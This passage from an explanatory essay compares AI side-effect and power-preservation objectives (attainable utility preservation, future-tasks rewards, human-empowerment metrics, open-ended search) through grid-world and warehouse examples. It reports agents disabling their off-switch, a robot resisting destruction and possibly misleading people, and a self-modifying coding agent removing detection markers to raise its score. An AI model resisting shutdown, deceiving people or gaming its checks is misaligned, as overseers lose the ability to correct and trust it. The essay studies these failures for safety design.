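Suppose a delivery earns 1, and doing nothing would leave three auxiliary objectives with attainable values of 10, 8 and 6. A shortcut that topples a shelf changes these to 4, 8 and 3. The changes add up to 9, which is 0.375 of the original total of 24. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the shortcut's reward falls to about 0.75. The robot will prefer a detour that earns 0.9 and hardly affects the auxiliary objectives.

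The auxiliary objectives don't have to resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues used 30 random objectives in most tests, and as few as five were enough to produce careful behaviour. A toppled shelf gets in the way of many goals, so a robot that preserves its ability to pursue arbitrary goals will often preserve its ability to pursue the intended one too.

The method was tested in five grid worlds. The robot could wedge a crate in a corner, bump into a person, disable its off-switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt where it would break, or stop a pallet from reaching someone. The full method avoided all five side effects. An ordinary reward maximiser caused the first three.

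The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. A robot that is about to be switched off can greatly increase its ability to pursue almost any goal by disabling the switch, and a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

A version that looked only one step ahead disabled the switch anyway. If the auxiliary objective gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays on, with a discount rate of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the robot could still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty is therefore based on a difference of 1, although the robot would lose 250 by being switched off. Comparing longer sequences of events corrected this.

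Even the longer comparison misses some delayed effects. In an example by Krakovna and colleagues, a robot has to open the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The robot is penalised for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door afterwards doesn't remove the penalty. Once the robot is outside, doing nothing would lead to a broken vase, so a broken vase now counts as the normal outcome and the robot has no reason to go back and close the door.

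*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) lists three further limits of the original method. The robot has to work out the best way to pursue every auxiliary objective, there is no guarantee about how often it will break a safety rule, and there is no principled way to choose $\lambda$. In the grid worlds, setting $\lambda$ above 1 stopped the robot from ever finishing a task that ended the run, because ending the run removed all its other options.

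Krakovna and colleagues approach the problem from the other side, by rewarding a robot for leaving its surroundings fit for whatever task comes next. Their extra reward is

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\right]$$

where $F(i)$ is the probability that the next task is to reach goal $i$, and $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps this would take from state $s$. $\beta$ sets the importance of future tasks, and $D(s)$ is 1 at the end of the current task and $1-\gamma$ before that. If $\gamma = 0.9$, a goal two steps away counts for 0.81. A goal that needs an unbroken vase counts for nothing once the vase is broken.

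In this form, the reward leads a robot to interfere with people. In one of the test worlds, a restaurant conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer. If the customer ate the sushi, every future task involving it would become impossible, so the robot takes the dish away.

To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues compare the robot with an imaginary one that has followed a default course, such as doing nothing, from the start. The value of a future task then depends on whichever robot would take longer to complete it. If the customer eats the sushi by default, the imaginary robot can never complete a sushi task, so the real one gains nothing by taking the dish. The comparison also solves the door problem, because the vase stays unbroken if the robot never leaves home.

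However, it creates a different failure. Suppose the robot earns a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken by default, so an unbroken vase departs from the default. The robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

Closing the door and putting the vase back both undo an earlier effect. People want the robot to do the first and not the second, but a general measure of options can't distinguish between them. Krakovna and colleagues suggest handling this in the objective, for example by rewarding the robot for as long as the vase stays whole. With their method, the designer doesn't have to list everything the robot should leave alone, but still has to specify which effects the task is meant to achieve.

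Chance makes the comparison harder. If a visitor knocks over a vase on one visit in ten, the robot should let those accidents happen but avoid breaking the vase itself. It would need to know whether this visitor was going to knock the vase over, and Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to find that out except in a simulation. The calculation also grows quickly, and the exact method ran out of memory on a small grid with three boxes and three coins. An approximate version caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for a robot without the extra reward.

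### Widening people's choices

Preserving what a robot can do is an indirect way to protect people. A robot that holds the only key to a room can complete every task in it while everybody else is locked out. Heitzig and Potham (2025) propose making human power the objective in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. A person's power is, roughly, the number of goals they could achieve if they tried. The robot doesn't try to guess which goals people have, because goals change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

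Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derive much of a similar measure from a list of conditions that they think it should satisfy. The power of a person $h$, in bits, is

$$I_h = \log_2 \sum_g \left(C_h^g\right)^{\zeta}$$

where $C_h^g$ is the probability that the person achieves goal $g$ when they pursue it, reduced if it takes a long time. The parameter $\zeta$ is greater than 1, which favours reliable choices. With $\zeta = 2$, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit. A choice between two coin tosses offers four possible outcomes, each with a probability of 50%, and is worth 0 bits.

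Unlike Klyubin's empowerment, this measure takes human mistakes into account. A long menu gives people more options but also more chances to pick the wrong one. If a person's choices follow a standard model of imperfect rationality with precision $\beta_h$, the best number of options is

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}$$

For $\zeta = 2$ and $\beta_h = 2$, the robot would offer about six.

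The robot also has a reason to check its instructions. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who makes a mistake 10% of the time when giving or confirming an order. With a small discount for delay, a goal's value to that person is 0.891 if the robot obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks for confirmation once, and 0.958 if it asks twice. The robot should therefore ask only once, because a second question would lose more value through delay and mistaken refusals than it would gain by catching wrong orders.

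This design is suitable when people's goals change suddenly. Someone who has never shown interest in the basement may want to rescue documents from it during a flood. A robot that takes every goal in its model into account has a reason to keep the stairs clear, even if it has never learned that anyone cares about the documents.

It then has to decide whose options count. The robot adds up the power of everyone in its list of humans by the formula

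$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}$$

in which $\xi$ controls how strongly it protects those with the least power. Heitzig and Potham recognise that, on a large scale, somebody will have to decide who counts as human and how to treat changes in population. A person missing from the list has no weight at all, and the formula can't reveal the omission.

When people's options conflict, the robot's choice depends on $\xi$. Suppose three people have 1 bit of power each, meaning each can choose between two goals and reach either with certainty. With $\xi = 1$, the sum inside the formula is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If the robot removes one person's last choice and raises the other two to 3 bits each, the sum falls to 1 + 2 × 0.125 = 1.25. A smaller sum means more aggregate power, so the robot would make this change.

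A larger $\xi$ prevents this. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to $k$ others, each starting from 1 bit, can make up for the loss of one person's last bit if

$$k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$$

To protect one person against a million others, $\xi$ has to be about 20. But at that value, the robot would raise one person from 1 bit to 1.1 even if this reduced more than 780,000 others from 5 bits to 2, or from 32 goals they could be certain of reaching to four. Most people would probably reject both results. A value in between would make them less extreme, but whoever chooses it has to decide how much freedom everyone else may lose to protect one person's.

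The measure also does not reflect which goals a person can achieve. Krakovna and colleagues noticed the same problem with empowerment, which may not change if a robot replaces one reachable state with another. Someone who can no longer visit their children but can now visit a car park has lost no power by this measure. Heitzig and Potham suggest giving more weight to goals that people are likely to have. This would help, but the robot would again have to learn what people want.

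The robot's response to its own off-switch is more troubling. In the model, it usually lets people pause it, unless they would do so too often or suffer too much from its absence. It usually prevents them from destroying it, because they would permanently lose its help. This is reasonable if the robot's estimate of its own usefulness is right. But people most need to be able to destroy a robot when that estimate is badly wrong, and a robot relying on it would then stop them. The robot might also mislead people about each other's intentions if false beliefs helped them to coordinate.

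Heitzig and Potham report these results openly and call for independent attempts to find faults in the approach. They also have the robot choose better actions more often, but not always the best one, because their measure probably omits something important about power. Their examples are small models with known rules, so they don't show how a learned system would behave among real people.

### Open-ended systems

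A designer could instead give up the fixed target. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes et al., 2024) defines a system as open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new and learnable to some observer. Random static on a screen is always new, but studying it doesn't help anyone predict the next picture. A book is learnable, but a reader eventually finds nothing new in it. Scientific research has both properties, and Hughes and colleagues argue that an AI would need both to go beyond what people know.

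Under this definition, whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. If its results became too strange for people to learn from, it would no longer be open-ended for them, though it might still be for another AI. Requiring that people be able to learn from the results would therefore rule out some incomprehensible ones, but it would not make the system safe, since a recipe for a new poison can be both original and easy to follow.

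*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between control and creativity. People value open-ended search because it finds things they wouldn't have looked for, but this makes it hard to say in advance what it should avoid. In Picbreeder, for example, a supervisor who removed every image without an obvious use might have removed the crescent or the dish, and the skull would never have appeared.

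Checking only the final results would leave the search free. This works well for pictures, because a bad picture does no harm while it waits for inspection. It is less suitable for systems that produce working programs, because testing a program means running it. The search also has no natural end, so inspectors' misses add up. If one new result in 10,000 is dangerous and inspectors catch 99% of the dangerous ones, they will miss about one in the first million results and about 100 in the first hundred million.

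The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system whose coding agents modify their own code, provides a real case. Its researchers wanted to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One modified agent scored well by removing the markers the researchers used to detect these claims, although its instructions forbade this. The researchers could trace the change through the archive of earlier versions.

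This was an unforeseen maximum in a system built to preserve variety. The system kept many different agents but still scored them, so an agent could raise its score by disabling the measurement. An archive can make such a fault last longer, because later agents may descend from the one that cheated, but it also makes the fault easier to trace. *Hyperagents*, the 2026 successor, also lets agents rewrite the procedure for self-improvement, which leaves people with fewer fixed parts to inspect.

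A search with no measured goal would avoid this particular failure because it would have no score to exploit, but it would also have no basis for ranking a useful discovery above a harmful one. If novelty were its only guide, a new way of knocking over shelves would count as much as a new way of stacking them.

### The same flood for each design

Suppose the warehouse robot encounters a flood for the first time. Its sensors show a floor unlike any in its training. Its model predicts that driving through the water will be quicker than going round and that turning a valve will stop the leak, but it contains nothing about the live cable beside somebody's feet.

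| What guides the robot | Does it drive through the water? | Does it turn the valve? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery time alone | Yes | Only if the leak delays deliveries |
| Uncertain objective with cautious planning | No | Only if it has learned that people want this |
| Delivery time with a penalty for lost options | Yes, since it predicts no lasting change | Less readily than without the penalty |
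| Human choice | Only if this helps people to reach their goals | Yes, if the flood would leave people with fewer goals they can reach |
| Novelty | Perhaps, as an experiment | Perhaps, as an experiment |

Only the cautious robot avoids the water without knowing about the cable. It does so because its designer's instructions never covered a floor like this one, so it doesn't need to predict the injury. The option penalty can't help here, since it counts only the losses the model predicts.

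The result is different for the valve. Attainable utility preservation treats the robot's own interventions as changes to avoid, so it discourages turning the valve even when this would save the stock. The future-tasks method does not reward the robot for saving things that would have been lost by default. The robot guided by human choice has the best reason to act, but the same reason could lead it to resist someone who wanted to switch it off.

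None of these robots needs to revise its final goal to respond. The cautious robot changes its estimate of what its designer wants, but keeps trying to do what the designer wants. The other designs use fixed formulas. The designs differ in what they treat as valuable and in how they handle ignorance.

Designers can combine these approaches. A robot could search widely for plans in simulation, reject those that rely on unfamiliar conditions, and ask a person about the rest. But if water is leaking towards a fuse box, the robot would stop if it put caution first and turn the valve if it put people's options first, so the designers also have to decide which takes priority. If somebody can answer within a minute, the robot should usually ask. If the water will reach the fuse box in thirty seconds, the designers must already have decided whether the robot may act without an answer.
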